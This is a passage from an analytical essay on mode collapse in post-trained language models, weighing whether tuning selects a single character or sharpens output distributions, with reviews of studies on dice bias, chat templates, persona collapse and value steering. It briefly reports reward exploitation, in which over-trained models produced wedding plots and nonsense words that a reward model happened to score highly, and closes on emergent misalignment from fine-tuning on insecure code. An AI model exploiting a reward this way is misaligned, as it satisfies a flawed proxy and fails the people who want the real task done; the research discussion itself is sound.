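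Power sharpening can change which format is more common, because it preserves the ranking of individual answers but not of groups of answers. If the function format's 28% were divided among ten equally likely answers and the tagged code's 62% among a hundred, squaring every answer's probability would give the function format 67% of their combined share. Zhao and colleagues describe function-style code as simpler and more deterministic, so it may have gained from having its probability concentrated in fewer answers. Prose would not gain in this way, since it can express the same solution in many different words, so the larger model's preference for prose is harder to explain by power sharpening.

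Reward tilting doesn't fully explain the results either. With a β of 0.001, a correct answer's weight grows by a factor of exp(1,000), so wrong answers disappear from the target distribution. Each format's share is proportional to its starting share multiplied by its accuracy. If the function format solved a problem 40% of the time and tagged code solved it 20% of the time, their starting shares of 28% and 62% would become 47% and 53% of the target. A model that matched this target would still use both formats, but the real one almost entirely stopped using tagged code.

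This suggests that training moved the model past its target. A larger penalty seems to have limited this. With a β of 0.01, the first model kept some prose answers, its accuracy on one attempt was about the same, and its success within 64 attempts did not fall. This change barely affects the target, since exp(100) is also large enough to make wrong answers disappear. The larger penalty did not work reliably, because GRPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm, still converged on the function format at the same β. Yue and colleagues found that a penalty of 0.001 even reduced success within 128 attempts.

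By contrast, expert iteration, a form of imitation, shifted the models only mildly towards one format, though they also learned less than with PPO. Zhao and colleagues drew 64 answers to each problem, kept the distinct correct ones and trained the base model on them with SFT. They repeated this for several rounds, restarting from the same base model each time. One round imitates something close to the reward-tilted target, so the calculation above would predict a mild shift. Removing duplicate answers also helps to preserve variety.

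### Narrowing inside the winning format

One of the small models learned only from TinyGSM, so it had no other dataset's format to choose. PPO still made its answers more uniform. TinyGSM solutions usually begin with a docstring, a note inside the code that repeats the question. Before tuning, the model sometimes put this note in single quotation marks and sometimes in double, but during tuning it settled on one kind. Its answers also followed TinyGSM solutions more closely in copying the question and leaving out further comments.

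The choice of quotation mark doesn't affect whether an answer is correct, so a perfect trade-off between reward and drift would leave it unchanged. Selection between datasets cannot explain this small example of variety disappearing from a single source without a reward for the change. A defender of that explanation could split TinyGSM into one author who uses single quotes and another who uses double quotes, but only by choosing the sources to fit the collapse.

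Tuning did more than standardise the format. The larger model trained on all three datasets improved from 33.4% to 43.8% on MATH-500, a harder test not used in tuning. GPT-4.5 classified most of the mistakes that tuning corrected as misreadings of the question or errors of logic or algebra.

*Echo Chamber* is the best evidence here that selection and sharpening can occur together. Zhao and colleagues identified the sources before tuning, so they did not have to infer them from the collapsed answers. In the run that began with the two formats at 28% and 62%, the split among those formats and the remaining 10% had about 1.3 bits of entropy, nearly all of which disappeared. The TinyGSM-only model lost variety within its single source.

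However, the sources were formats, not characters. A different language model wrote each of the three datasets, so in a loose sense training selected an author. But a model can recognise a format from a function name or a tag, while a character has knowledge, opinions and a manner that should appear across many subjects, and these experiments tested only mathematics. They do not show whether a base model separates people as cleanly as it separates marked datasets, or whether tuning selects among people in the same way.

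### Wedding parties and a desperate summary

For the two over-trained OpenAI models in janus's post, neither a speaker nor a dataset is an obvious candidate for selection. One of them, trained using an automatic measure of positive sentiment, turned all its stories into wedding parties. Usually the plot moved to the wedding fairly naturally, but in at least one case the model ended the story with a section break and started a new one about a wedding.

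Christiano, who had told janus about the model, thought that the sentiment measure was weak and probably more confident about weddings than about other happy events, so a wedding was the best-scoring continuation for any story. He contrasted this with text-davinci-002, whose training rewarded answers that did what the user asked, so different prompts led it to different repeated answers. On this explanation, how widely a model repeats a topic or answer across prompts depends on how many of those prompts it scores well on.

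It is hard to identify a character behind this collapse. Many different narrators could tell stories that end in weddings, and the collapse affected the plot rather than the narrator. Under Jozdien's account, the model could be simulating a world where everything leads to a wedding, but the account would have to predict that world in advance.

The other model summarised posts from an advice forum. Its template contained strange words such as "thoghtwise", which probably weren't the habits of any group of writers in the training text and look more like accidents that the reward model happened to score highly. The template also often ended by begging for help with "pls halp". This does sound like a particular kind of person, and a selection account might treat it as one, but the begging tone could have become common for the same reason as the strange words.

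### Does a general cause leave room for selection?

Simulator theorists can accept all of these results. Collapse in an image model doesn't show that a chatbot collapses for the same reason, and optimisation may cause collapse by favouring one character when a model has several. *Echo Chamber* makes this more plausible, since reward training concentrated the model's output on one source when the base model had several.

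The reply protects simulator theory from refutation, but it does not turn collapse into evidence of character selection, because we would expect optimisation to cause collapse with or without characters.

Evidence for selection would have to be something we wouldn't expect from optimisation alone. In *Echo Chamber*, when the model settled on TinyGSM's function format, it also adopted the dataset's other features, such as repeating the question in a docstring, although only correct answers were rewarded. This is easy to explain, because those features nearly always occur together in the training text. A person's habits are more loosely connected, so if an assistant's habits changed together, that would be stronger evidence for selection.

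## Is the lost variety between characters or within one?

Pure selection should remove the variety between characters but keep the variety within the chosen one, whereas power sharpening should reduce both. The most detailed measurements of variety during post-training come from the Olmo 3 models. These measure only total variety, but the stage at which a model loses variety gives some indication of which kind it is losing.

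### Where Olmo 3 loses its variety

Karouzos and colleagues compared thirteen versions of Olmo 3, each with 7 billion parameters. One is the base model. Three come from the Think line, which writes out its reasoning before answering, and three from the Instruct line, which answers directly. The other six, called RL-Zero, had only reinforcement learning, with rewards for mathematics, code, following instructions or more general tasks. The fifteen test tasks included school mathematics, programming, summaries, stories and questions on which people's values differ.

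For each prompt, they averaged the distance between the embeddings of every pair of answers. The table gives each change as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over the fifteen tasks.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

The Think line did nearly all its narrowing during SFT. The Instruct line lost another 23 points during DPO, and this later loss is harder for the selection account to explain. By then the model had trained on about 2.2 million examples of assistant answers, but DPO still cut the variety of its news summaries by 66% on one test and 71% on another. A model that already answers as an assistant has few other kinds of speaker left to rule out, so this looks like a loss within the character. A defender of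 the selection account could reply that SFT left several versions of the Assistant possible and DPO chose among them, which distances between embeddings cannot rule out.

The RL-Zero result fits both accounts. A selection theorist can say that these models kept the other characters because they never learned to be an assistant. On the sharpening account, a reward for correct mathematics doesn't push a model towards particular stories. The training also seems to have changed the models little. They solved between 50% and 61% of the GSM8K word problems at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the finished Think model. The RL-Zero models' 93% average for variety also includes some large losses. On Alpaca, a set of general instructions, three of the six models lost between 44% and 51% of the base model's variety.

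### Fewer meanings in as many words

The contrast between variety in wording and variety in meaning is sharpest for stories. The base model's sixteen answers to a story prompt amounted to about 6.9 different stories, while the finished assistants' answers amounted to about 2.6. Over the same training, a measure of how many distinct phrases the answers contain rose from 0.23 to 0.80 in the Think line. Part of that rise may only mean that the tuned model repeats itself less within a story. A language model judge preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons.

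Power sharpening does not easily explain this pattern, because it favours the likeliest wording of a story as well as the likeliest plot. A reward that depends on content but not phrasing would narrow only the plots. Pure selection does not easily explain the pattern either, because 2.6 would then have to be the chosen writer's natural range, and that is implausibly small. If tuning also refined the character, some of the variety was lost within that character.

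Karouzos and colleagues also used a classifier that judges whether one sentence supports another, contradicts it or does neither. On PRISM, a collection of questions about contested values, the Think model's answers lost 78% of their variety in meaning, yet they still contradicted one another more often than they agreed, unlike the Instruct model's answers. One person with settled opinions should not take opposite sides from one attempt to the next, so the Think result is a poor match for a single fixed character. The contradictions could also be incoherence, and Karouzos and colleagues say they cannot tell which. Their measures also cannot show which points of view a model has lost, which is the information most needed to assess the selection account.

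### Errors and real narrowing

Some loss of variety is desirable. If a base model gives eight different wrong answers to a sum and the tuned model gives none, variety has fallen because the tuned model has stopped making mistakes. On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety among all the answers and among only the correct ones. If the average distance between answers fell from 0.30 to 0.10 among all answers and from 0.20 to 0.10 among correct ones, they would count half of the overall fall as real narrowing, because that half remains when errors are excluded.

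| Task | Share of the loss that is real narrowing |
|---|---|
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
| Mathematics (three tests) | 57–64% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Programming problems (HumanEval) | under 10% |

The HumanEval figure probably understates the narrowing, because the tuned model's correct programs had similar structures. On GSM8K, the base model got about 8.5 of its sixteen answers right, with the equivalent of 1.7 different solutions among them. The assistants got about fifteen right, with the equivalent of 1.3 to 1.6 different solutions. The correct solutions therefore varied little both before and after tuning.

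Lost variety can include both errors and correct answers, whether it was between characters or within one. Two good tutors may prefer different methods, so a model that settles on one tutor gives a narrower range of correct answers. A single tutor also makes occasional slips, and training can remove those without changing who is speaking.

Karouzos and colleagues also made the Think models answer without reasoning first, to test whether the reasoning was making the answers alike. Variety stayed low on most tasks, and they concluded that training had built the collapse into the weights. Their figures for summaries do not fit this conclusion. When the models summarized a set of online posts without reasoning, the variety measure doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. Summary quality also dropped steeply, so some of the recovered variety may consist of bad summaries.

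### Two teachers or two characters?

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the Think line's loss of variety during SFT to the uniformity of its examples, which came from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. A simulator theorist can describe this imitation of narrow data as selection among characters. Each teacher is an agent that produces text, so on this view a model trained on 2.3 million of their answers has learned to play two characters instead of the many it could play before.

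A student that matched the examples perfectly would give the same answers on either reading. But uncertainty about which of two teachers is speaking contributes at most 1 bit of entropy, which limits how much the characters can explain. The rest must be variety within a teacher. Both teachers had also been post-trained. If that had already made their answers repetitive, the student copied the repetitiveness along with the character, and we would still need to explain how post-training caused it.

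A better test is to change the number of characters in the tuning examples and see how the output changes. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* does this with short synthetic stories, each labelled with the persona of its writer. The researchers built training sets of about 200,000 stories with only eight, twelve or twenty-three personas. They tuned a 2.5-billion-parameter model on each set, then used a language model to label the personas in the tuned model's stories. After ordinary SFT, the personas in the output were more varied when those in the examples were more varied.

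SFT therefore has no built-in tendency to settle on one character. The number of characters that remain after training depends on how many the examples contain, as narrow-data imitation predicts. Selection theorists can accept this, since examples by twenty-three writers are evidence for all twenty-three. But then they must explain why ordinary assistant data would be evidence for a single speaker with a narrow range, and a natural answer is that the data is uniform.

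### Separating the subject from the answer

The main proposal in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* is to divide an answer's probability into two factors:

P(y|x) = Σ_z R(z|x) Q(y|x,z)

Here z is the meaning of the answer, such as its topic, setting and people. R is the probability of choosing that meaning for prompt x, and Q is the probability of the answer y given that meaning. (The original uses an integral instead of a sum.) The equation has the same form as the mixture of characters, but z is what someone writes about, and one person can write about many things.

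Ordinary SFT changes both factors. If the examples cover few subjects, the model learns a narrow R along with a better Q. To prevent this, the researchers trained models from scratch on documents with short tags before each passage describing its content. During SFT, they showed the models tags for each example answer but did not train them to predict the tags. The models learned how to answer given a subject, while the way they chose subjects stayed close to what they had learned in pre-training. The finished models first write tags and then an answer that fits them.

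The table shows the variety of stories from the 2.5-billion-parameter models, averaged over eight features such as location, genre and the main character's name.

| Model | Entropy score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary base model | 8.56 |
| After ordinary SFT | 6.88 |
| After SFT with anchored tags | 8.30 |
| The anchored model, answering without tags | 7.01 |

Anchoring the tags prevented about 85% of the loss, and scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed within about a point of ordinary SFT. So a model can learn to answer as an assistant while keeping nearly all the base model's range of subjects. This counts against the idea that adopting the assistant character is enough to narrow the stories. One could object that the tags assign the model its subjects, and that it might choose the same subject every time without them. The last row of the table fits this objection, since the same model's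 variety fell almost to the level of ordinary SFT when it wrote no tags.

The same work found that larger base models write more varied stories than smaller ones, but larger tuned models write less varied ones. Variety was also lower in models that fitted the tuning data more closely or were tuned on more of it. A closer fit to uniform examples directly explains the lower variety. A simulator theorist could say instead that a larger model infers more precisely who wrote the examples.

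These experiments measure the spread of meanings but do not show how much answers with the same meaning vary. The synthetic stories are labeled by both topic and persona, so a researcher could address the question more directly by comparing the spread of topics within each persona before and after tuning.

### Studies that look for characters

An early attempt to detect characters in tuned models' writing borrowed the idea of the implied author from literary theory. The implied author is the person a reader would infer from a text, who may differ from its actual writer. In *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration*, Hamilton (2024) asked three tuned OpenAI models for stories. The prompts specified the author's education, ethnicity, gender and sexual orientation, and also varied the kind of story and its intended reader. A program then grouped the 4,374 stories by shared vocabulary.

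The newest of the three models, gpt-3.5-turbo, reused the same names and devices whichever author it was prompted to write as. The names Amara, Rachel and Mary kept appearing, and one cluster of stories involved a man called Kofi, a tree and a village. The program found no coherent topic in most of the stories from the two older models. Hamilton concluded that gpt-3.5-turbo was close to losing the ability to write as different authors.

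However, this design can't show whether the variety was lost between characters or within one. The prompt options give 1,458 combinations, so each model wrote one story per combination, and a single story can't be used to measure how much a given author's stories vary. Shared topics are also only a rough guide to authorship, since two people can write about the same village. The comparison had no base model, so the results show how the tuned models differ from each other but not what tuning changed.

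*Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, 2026) includes a base model and sorts advice into five personas. A Healer comforts and a Stoic challenges, and both respect the person's judgement. An Enabler offers comfort that bypasses that judgement, a Doomer criticises harshly and offers no way forward, and a Technician gives neutral practical help. Across 1,280 situations from Reddit, 46% of human replies fit the Healer persona, compared with between 91% and 99.8% of replies from GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

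They then followed the Instruct line of Olmo 3 through training, using 1,652 situations. The Healer share was 26.9% in the base model, 70.2% after SFT, 78.2% after DPO and 74.0% in the final model. Over 90% of the overall rise came during SFT, before any preference training. Raters' general preference for comforting answers cannot directly explain that part of the rise, although it may have influenced which examples the developers chose.

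This is the clearest sign so far that tuning moves a model towards one recognisable manner, and that manner is the one we would expect on the selection account. It is weaker evidence about variety. Three language models judged the replies, and the Healer share rose in all three sets of judgments, but the range of personas shrank only in GPT-5.4-nano's. The Healer share can rise without any loss of variety if Healer replaces another favourite. For example, a model that gives 27% Healer replies and 73% Technician replies is exactly as varied as one with the percentages reversed.

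"Persona" also has a narrower meaning here than "character". Kumar and colleagues use it for the approach a single reply takes. A good adviser would comfort one person and challenge another, so a model that comforts everyone has lost a range that one character could have had. They also count personas across different situations, whereas mode collapse concerns repeated answers to one prompt. In one test that does cover repeated answers, they drew six replies from the final model to each situation and checked whether any took a constructive version of the approach in the human reply. At least one did in 97.2% of the situations that called for support, but in only 7.9% of those that called for a challenge.

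Further tuning on human replies restored the variety. The effective number of personas rose from 2.33 to between 4.08 and 4.40, compared with 4.08 for the human replies. As with the synthetic stories, the variety of the output followed the variety of the examples. But the advice got worse, because many of the new supportive replies were enabling and many of the new challenging ones were cynical. Experienced advice-givers ranked these models above the original in only about a quarter of comparisons.

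*One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (2024) studies simulated individuals and concludes that alignment, meaning post-training to make models helpful and safe, reduces the diversity of their concepts. With simulated individuals, a researcher can compare the variation within one individual's answers to the variation between individuals. To support selection, the comparison would have to include the base model and show that only the variation between individuals had shrunk.

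Karouzos and colleagues, Hamilton, Kumar and colleagues, and *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* do not report variety between characters and variety within each character separately, before and after tuning. A researcher could measure variety within each character by having the base model play each one, and estimate variety between characters by sorting, by character, the answers the model gives when not assigned one. The researcher would then do the same with the tuned model, if it could still play the characters.

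### Dice and coins

Prompts about games of chance can help answer this question without the missing measurement, because honest reports of a fair roll have the same distribution whichever character gives them. Selecting a character therefore cannot explain a large loss of variety on these prompts.

In janus's dice prompts from *Mysteries of mode collapse*, the speaker only reports how a fair die landed, yet text-davinci-002 favoured the highest number available. janus remarked that the model was simulating either a weighted die or a dishonest reporter. If the base model already favoured high rolls, perhaps because people write about them more often, power sharpening could have increased the bias. Otherwise, power sharpening explains this result no better than selection does, as with the preference for 97.

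West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, made a larger comparison with a better-documented set of models. They compared the base versions of Llama 3.1, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, with four tuned versions of each. They asked each model for a random integer, "uniformly between 0 and 10", until they had 1,500 valid answers. The base models' answers were fairly evenly spread, with a slight bias towards 7. All the tuned versions had a much stronger bias towards 7, and Meta's own, Llama-Instruct, gave it most of the time. By a standard measure, the tuned models' answers were roughly ten or more times further from an even spread than the base models' answers.

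The base model already chose 7 most often, so this result fits power sharpening better than the preference for 97 did. But the bias persisted when West and Potts adjusted the temperature to account for the difference in entropy. For single-token answers, that adjustment should have undone pure power sharpening.

The models also played hide-and-seek against a program that had access to their probabilities and always searched the most likely place. With seven hiding places, the program would find a perfectly random player 14% of the time. It found the 70-billion-parameter base model 25% of the time and a version with only SFT 47% of the time. It found versions that had also had preference training at least 65% of the time. As with the Olmo 3 summaries, much of the loss came after SFT had already produced an assistant.

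There is less evidence for coin flips. West and Potts cite a 2024 study in which Katherine Van Koevering and Jon Kleinberg found that language models avoid repeating the previous result. They also noticed an effect of alignment, though they hadn't set out to study it. In the closest controlled experiment, by GX-Chen and colleagues, a small model collapsed when choosing between 1 and 2.

### Is the character a person naming a number?

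A defender of selection can reply that the Assistant is modelled on people, and people are bad at choosing at random. On this view, the base model's text includes both people who name numbers and programs that generate them. Tuning selects a person, so the person's habits become stronger.

Several of West and Potts's results support this. A preference for 7 is a well-known human habit. When asked for ten random numbers from 0 to 10, every tuned model most often produced a sequence with no repeats. People also avoid repeats because they look unrandom, but only about one in 650 truly random sequences of this kind has none. The base models' sequences most often had three repeats, as truly random ones do. In rock-paper-scissors, the tuned models became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, which West and Potts also describe as typical of people. A general tendency to concentrate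 probability would not obviously produce these human habits.

The reply still has to explain the size of the effect. If many people received the same request and far fewer than half said 7, a human habit would explain why Llama-Instruct favoured 7 but not why it said 7 so often. One could suppose that the Assistant is an individual with an unusually strong preference for 7, but then the theory could fit any number.

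The dice wording tests the reply more directly, and the reply does poorly. Someone reading out the result of a fair die can't express a favourite, so the reply works only if the speaker has no die and is inventing the roll. A chatbot might do that. *Picking a Random Number* reproduces Kimi K2.5's written reasoning about a request for a dice roll, in which the model writes that an AI has no physical dice and then proposes to "pick" one number after another. But this is one example from a different model, and janus's prompts stated that a die had supplied the number. To support the reply, someone would need to show that a base model playing a person who invents dice rolls also favours the highest number.

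Another of janus's observations is more favourable to selection. text-davinci-002's numbers in imitation Python sessions were more even than davinci's, but they became much less even when janus put the same kind of code inside a chat. The model could evidently still produce an even spread, depending on what seemed to be answering. Selection explains this if the chat brings back the Assistant. A habit learned on chat-like prompts explains it equally well, since the tuning examples resembled those prompts. A prompt that has a human speaker but is not a chat, such as a scene in a novel where a croupier calls out the numbers, would help to separate the two explanations. The croupier's numbers should be uneven if the human speaker matters, and about as even as the base model's if the chat format matters.

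## Can a collapsed model still play the other characters?

If tuning only changes which character answers by default, prompting for a different character should bring that character back with its usual habits. If tuning has damaged the distribution itself, prompting should bring back only part of what the base model could do. Some prompts restore a lot of variety, but some kinds of tuning leave a model much worse at taking a point of view it took easily before.

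### Prompts that restore variety

*Mysteries of mode collapse* contains two early examples of recovery. In the first, text-davinci-002 gave more evenly distributed random numbers than davinci when both were given the Python prompt. code-davinci-002, the actual base model of text-davinci-002, did better than either, so the recovery was large but incomplete.

In the second example, Riley Goodside had posted his attempts to get a GPT-3 model, probably text-davinci-002, to describe the shapes of letters. It described them all with similar combinations of rectangles and lines. janus then wrote a prompt with several sample descriptions, each taking a different approach, and text-davinci-002 gave fairly accurate answers. Tuning had not erased the model's ability to describe letters, although asking the plain question was no longer enough to elicit it.

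Verbalized Sampling is a more general method. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee, each with its probability, instead of asking for one joke. Zhang and colleagues designed the method to get around raters' preference for typical text. They report 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety in creative writing as with a direct request, and no loss of factual accuracy or safety.

Most of the gain from Verbalized Sampling may come from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the original Verbalized Sampling prompt with a plain request for all the answers to a simple question. With up to a hundred answers per question, GPT-4o covered 93% of the possible answers with the plain request and 78% with Verbalized Sampling. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92% and 89%.

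A varied list is weak evidence that other characters have survived, because a single character can list five jokes. It isn't evidence against sharpening either. Suppose a tuned model tells the same coffee joke 99% of the time when asked for one joke. If asked for five, it probably won't repeat that joke five times, because lists in the training text rarely repeat an item. Even a model that always gave its single most probable list would produce five different jokes. To find out whether asking for a list restores the base model's range, an experimenter would need to collect many lists and check whether they all contain the same five jokes.

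### Chat templates

Developers wrap conversations in a chat template, a fixed set of markers that show where each turn begins and whether the user or the assistant is speaking. The tuning examples contain these markers, and a chatbot's software adds them to every message. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five tuned models the same instructions with and without the template, on nine tasks. Answers were more varied without the template in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task. When they asked a model for a random piece of news 1,024 times, the stories were overwhelmingly scientific with the template, but covered a broad mix of topics without it, including sport, health and politics.

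They then removed the template in stages to find out which part mattered. Replacing the special markers with meaningless ones made only a modest difference. Plain-text labels for the user and the assistant gave more variety than the full template, but much less than the bare instruction. The selection account can explain this easily, since the label "assistant" names the character. But the labels also make a prompt look like a tuning example, and the version with meaningless markers kept the word "user", so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

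Removing the template increased variety more reliably than asking for variety inside it. When Yun and colleagues told a small Llama model to be creative, its travel recommendations became more varied than with the bare instruction, but its stories barely changed and its book recommendations became less varied.

The template also affects the metaphors for time that models from many companies share. When *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) repeated the request for a metaphor without the template, the responses included mirrors, architects, currencies and shadows as well as the usual rivers and weavers.

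Removing the chat template can recover some variety, but it can also make a tuned model worse at tasks. Yun and colleagues tuned a base model, Llama-3.2-3B, on ordinary assistant examples in the chat format. The tuned model solved 39% of the GSM8K word problems with the template and 24% without it, close to the base model's 26%. On a test of precise instruction-following, it scored 31% with the template and 16% without it, compared with 18% for the base model. On these tests, removing the template largely undid the benefits of tuning. On the selection account, this is because the prompt no longer selects the Assistant. A simpler description is that tuning changed the model's behaviour mainly on prompts that look like the tuning examples.

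Another of their experiments doesn't fit that simpler description well. They tuned a second copy of the base model on the same data without a template and tested it on bare instructions, so the test prompts matched the tuning format. It followed precise instructions as well as the first copy did with its template, but its answers were more varied on eight of the nine tasks. Matching the tuning format therefore doesn't always cause the same loss of variety, possibly because a fixed marker that appears in every example becomes a strong cue for whatever the examples have in common, whereas bare instructions differ from one another and resemble ordinary text. A selection theorist could add that the marker identifies the speaker, and that without it the model has to infer who is answering. However, the gain in variety was small on two of the three story tasks, and these are single runs of a small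 model.

### Recovery without characters

Sharpening can also depend on the prompt. We can write this version of the sharpening account as

q(y|x) ∝ p(y|x)^α(x)

where the power α(x) is well above 1 for prompts that resemble the tuning examples and close to 1 for others. Suppose a base model, asked for random news, writes about science 30% of the time and about each of seven other subjects 10% of the time. If the template raises α to 4, science rises to 92%. Without the template α is 1, and the original mix returns. The same network gives both results, and the formula contains no characters.

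Reward tilting can depend on the prompt in the same way. Its target differs from the base model only where rewards differ, so a network trained with rewards on chats might change little on other text. Variety returns with a Python session or a bare instruction, as we would expect under either selection or prompt-dependent sharpening.

Solutions to math problems depend on the prompt in a similar way, although no speaker is involved. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) removed hints about how to solve a problem but kept the problem and answer format the same. For some commercial models, this changed how concentrated the solutions were. On one math task, small models that the researchers had trained kept giving similar solutions even without the hint.

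An experiment could separate the effect of character from that of format by comparing chats in which the model plays a novelist with plain documents that quote a helpful AI assistant. Variety should be low wherever the assistant speaks if the selection account is right, or in the chats, whoever speaks, if the format matters instead.

### Training a model towards one side

Dierking and colleagues tested directly whether a model can still express a view it was trained against. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that express opposite values. The choices include whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it flexible, and whether to argue with a team leader or defer to the leader's experience. The questions cover six pairs of opposing values, such as individualism and collectivism.

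For each pair, they trained two copies of a model, one to prefer each side. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, and also used DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama-3.1. No training question dealt with work or family, so they could use these subjects to test whether the effects carried over to new topics.

They measured a model's default answer, its steerability and its recognition. The default is the answer a model gives when the prompt doesn't mention values. For steerability, the prompt describes one side and tells the model to answer accordingly. For recognition, the prompt describes one side and asks which of the two answers expresses it. In both tests, a question counts only if the model succeeds for both sides. They also asked the model to answer in its own words, and another language model rated those answers on a seven-point scale.

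The table gives results for Llama-3.1, averaged over its twelve copies. The last column shows the effect of further training, which I discuss below.

| Measure | Before training | After SFT towards one side | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default answer on the trained side | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Steerable | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognised | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Own words: default (4 = neutral, 7 = trained side) | 4.0 | 6.1 | 5.4 |
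| Own words: follows instructions (7 = fully) | 6.3 | 5.9 | 6.6 |

After SFT, the copies chose the trained side's answer on almost every question, even when told to do the opposite. They did so equally on questions about work and family. Memorised answers can't easily explain this, because the pattern extended to subjects that the training questions never mentioned.

In the DPO runs, the model's default behavior collapsed almost completely at every strength of the drift penalty. Steerability stayed above 80% with the strongest penalty but fell below 25% with the weakest. Pure selection therefore roughly predicts the effects of light training, where the penalty was strong, but it doesn't explain the loss of steerability under heavier training.

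The pattern was less clear with RLHF. Weakening the penalty strengthened the default, as expected, but the model's steerability when answering in its own words fell mainly with longer training. The runs with strong penalties ended less steerable than those with the weakest. Several of these models also gave little probability to either permitted answer, which makes their multiple-choice scores hard to interpret.

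Dierking and colleagues also simulated disagreement among raters in the RLHF runs. With the weakest penalty, the default was about as one-sided when ratings split 75 to 25 (93%) as when they were unanimous (92%). A 55 to 45 split still gave 70%. This fits reward tilting well. The reward learned from the 75 to 25 ratings almost always scored the majority's answer higher, and training amplified the difference. The reward learned from the 55 to 45 ratings barely separated the two answers, but training with a very weak penalty can amplify even a small gap.

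Ordinary post-training is rarely this one-sided, but released models seem to have a milder form of the problem. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) reports that tuned models adapt poorly to information in the prompt, while base models do it well. Models tuned with the paper's own method matched the base models in 28 of 33 free-text comparisons, did better in four and worse in one, so some kinds of post-training can preserve steerability.

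### Was the opposing view lost or hidden?

Recognition also failed on most of the questions where steering failed. Dierking and colleagues treat this as a sign that the models could not tell which answer fit the requested view. In a smaller group of failures, the model identified the right answer but did not give it when told to, which looks more like refusal.

The recognition scores may overstate the loss of knowledge. A model has to be right about both sides to succeed on a question, so random guessing would score 25%, and always choosing the trained side's answer would score 0%. The score of 11% suggests that much of the failure was a habit of choosing one kind of answer. The same models could often still argue in their own words for a view that they would no longer choose from a list. Their score for following instructions to take the opposing side fell from 6.3 to 5.1, which is still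 on the requested side of neutral.

Dierking and colleagues then trained the collapsed Llama models further, using only recognition questions. Steerability rose to 95%, and the default stayed on the trained side for 90% of questions. Steerability in text the models wrote themselves ended higher than it had been at the start.

The one-sided training may have blocked access to the opposing view without erasing it. The further training restored the ability to argue for both sides after only a small number of updates, even though it contained no arguments for either side and no instructions to adopt a view. By contrast, when Kumar and colleagues restored variety by tuning on human advice, the new examples themselves contained the missing kinds of answer.

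Alternatively, the models may have learned the skill afresh. Recognition questions teach a model to connect the description of a value with the answer that expresses it, and steering depends on the same connection. As Dierking and colleagues point out, the two kinds of prompt are also worded similarly. Results from a second dataset, of political survey questions, support this reading. Llama-3.1 was steerable on 46% of these questions at the start and 31% after one-sided training, and recognition training then raised this to 66%. If such training can produce more steerability than the original model showed, a return to the original level doesn't prove that the old ability was intact.

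The first reading seems more likely for most of the loss on CDEval, given how well the collapsed models still wrote in their own words. Training recognition on one pair of values and testing steering on another would be a useful check, because any recovery would be harder to attribute to learning the relevant answers.

Neither reading settles whether the opposing view came back with its usual variety, because Dierking and colleagues sampled one free-text answer to each question under each instruction. They could measure which side the models took, but not how many different arguments the models gave for it. Pure selection predicts that both the opposing view and its variety of arguments should recover.

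### Crowds of prompted characters

*The Chameleon's Limit* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a larger set of prompted characters with 2,058 people in the United States. It built 1,144 personas from 26 attributes, including age, country, politics, occupation and hobbies. Eight tuned models played each persona and filled in a 44-item personality questionnaire.

The human answers were spread fairly evenly, while most models' answers formed clusters. Coverage, the share of human respondents with at least one simulated persona nearby, ranged from 6% to 80%. The personas from the model with 80% coverage still varied in only about half as many independent ways as people did. Those from MiniMax-M2-Her, a model made for role-play, varied in more ways than people did, but the model had the lowest coverage, so most of its personas were unlike any real respondent.

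Models that followed their instructions closely tended to exaggerate. Each persona had a low, neutral or high level of each personality trait. For Qwen3-32B, the gap between the average scores of the high and low personas was about 13.7 times the typical spread within each group. Psychologists would call a ratio of 2 huge. The gap cannot exceed 4 points on a five-point scale, so the spread within each group was less than 0.3 points. Personas with the same level of a trait answered almost identically, even when they had different ages, jobs and countries.

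This is a loss of variety between characters, even though the prompts named them. Pure selection does not explain this well, because each character should still show its own habits when named. However, part of the clustering may come from the prompts, since a description with three levels per trait encourages three kinds of answer, and human participants received no such labels.

Each persona introduced itself three times, and Xiao and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in seven language features came from differences between personas rather than between one persona's attempts. The share ranged from 17% to 51% across eight models, and in seven of them most of the variation was between attempts by the same persona. On average, 89% of the introductions mentioned the persona's gender and 86% mentioned its country, but only 23% mentioned its social class.

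After further training to role-play characters from literature, a Llama model's coverage fell from 47% to 16%, and it gave the middle answer to 84% of the personality questions. But the same model used the widest range of answers on a set of moral dilemmas, so its narrowness depended on the task.

All eight models were post-trained. Xiao and colleagues left out base models because they don't reliably follow instructions to play a persona. Their results show that post-trained models play a group of personas badly, but not that post-training is the reason, since a base model might do no better.

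### Damage to the ability to play characters

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, compare four models before and after fine-tuning them on insecure computer code, which can make a model behave harmfully on unrelated subjects. They distinguish two possible effects. The training may give more weight to a darker version of the Assistant and leave the other characters unchanged, which is selection. Or it may damage the model's ability to represent characters and keep them distinct, which they call persona-model collapse.

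To test for the second effect, they had each model answer thirty questions about moral values as each of a hundred personas, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants. They repeated every question ten times. As a control, they trained additional copies on secure code.

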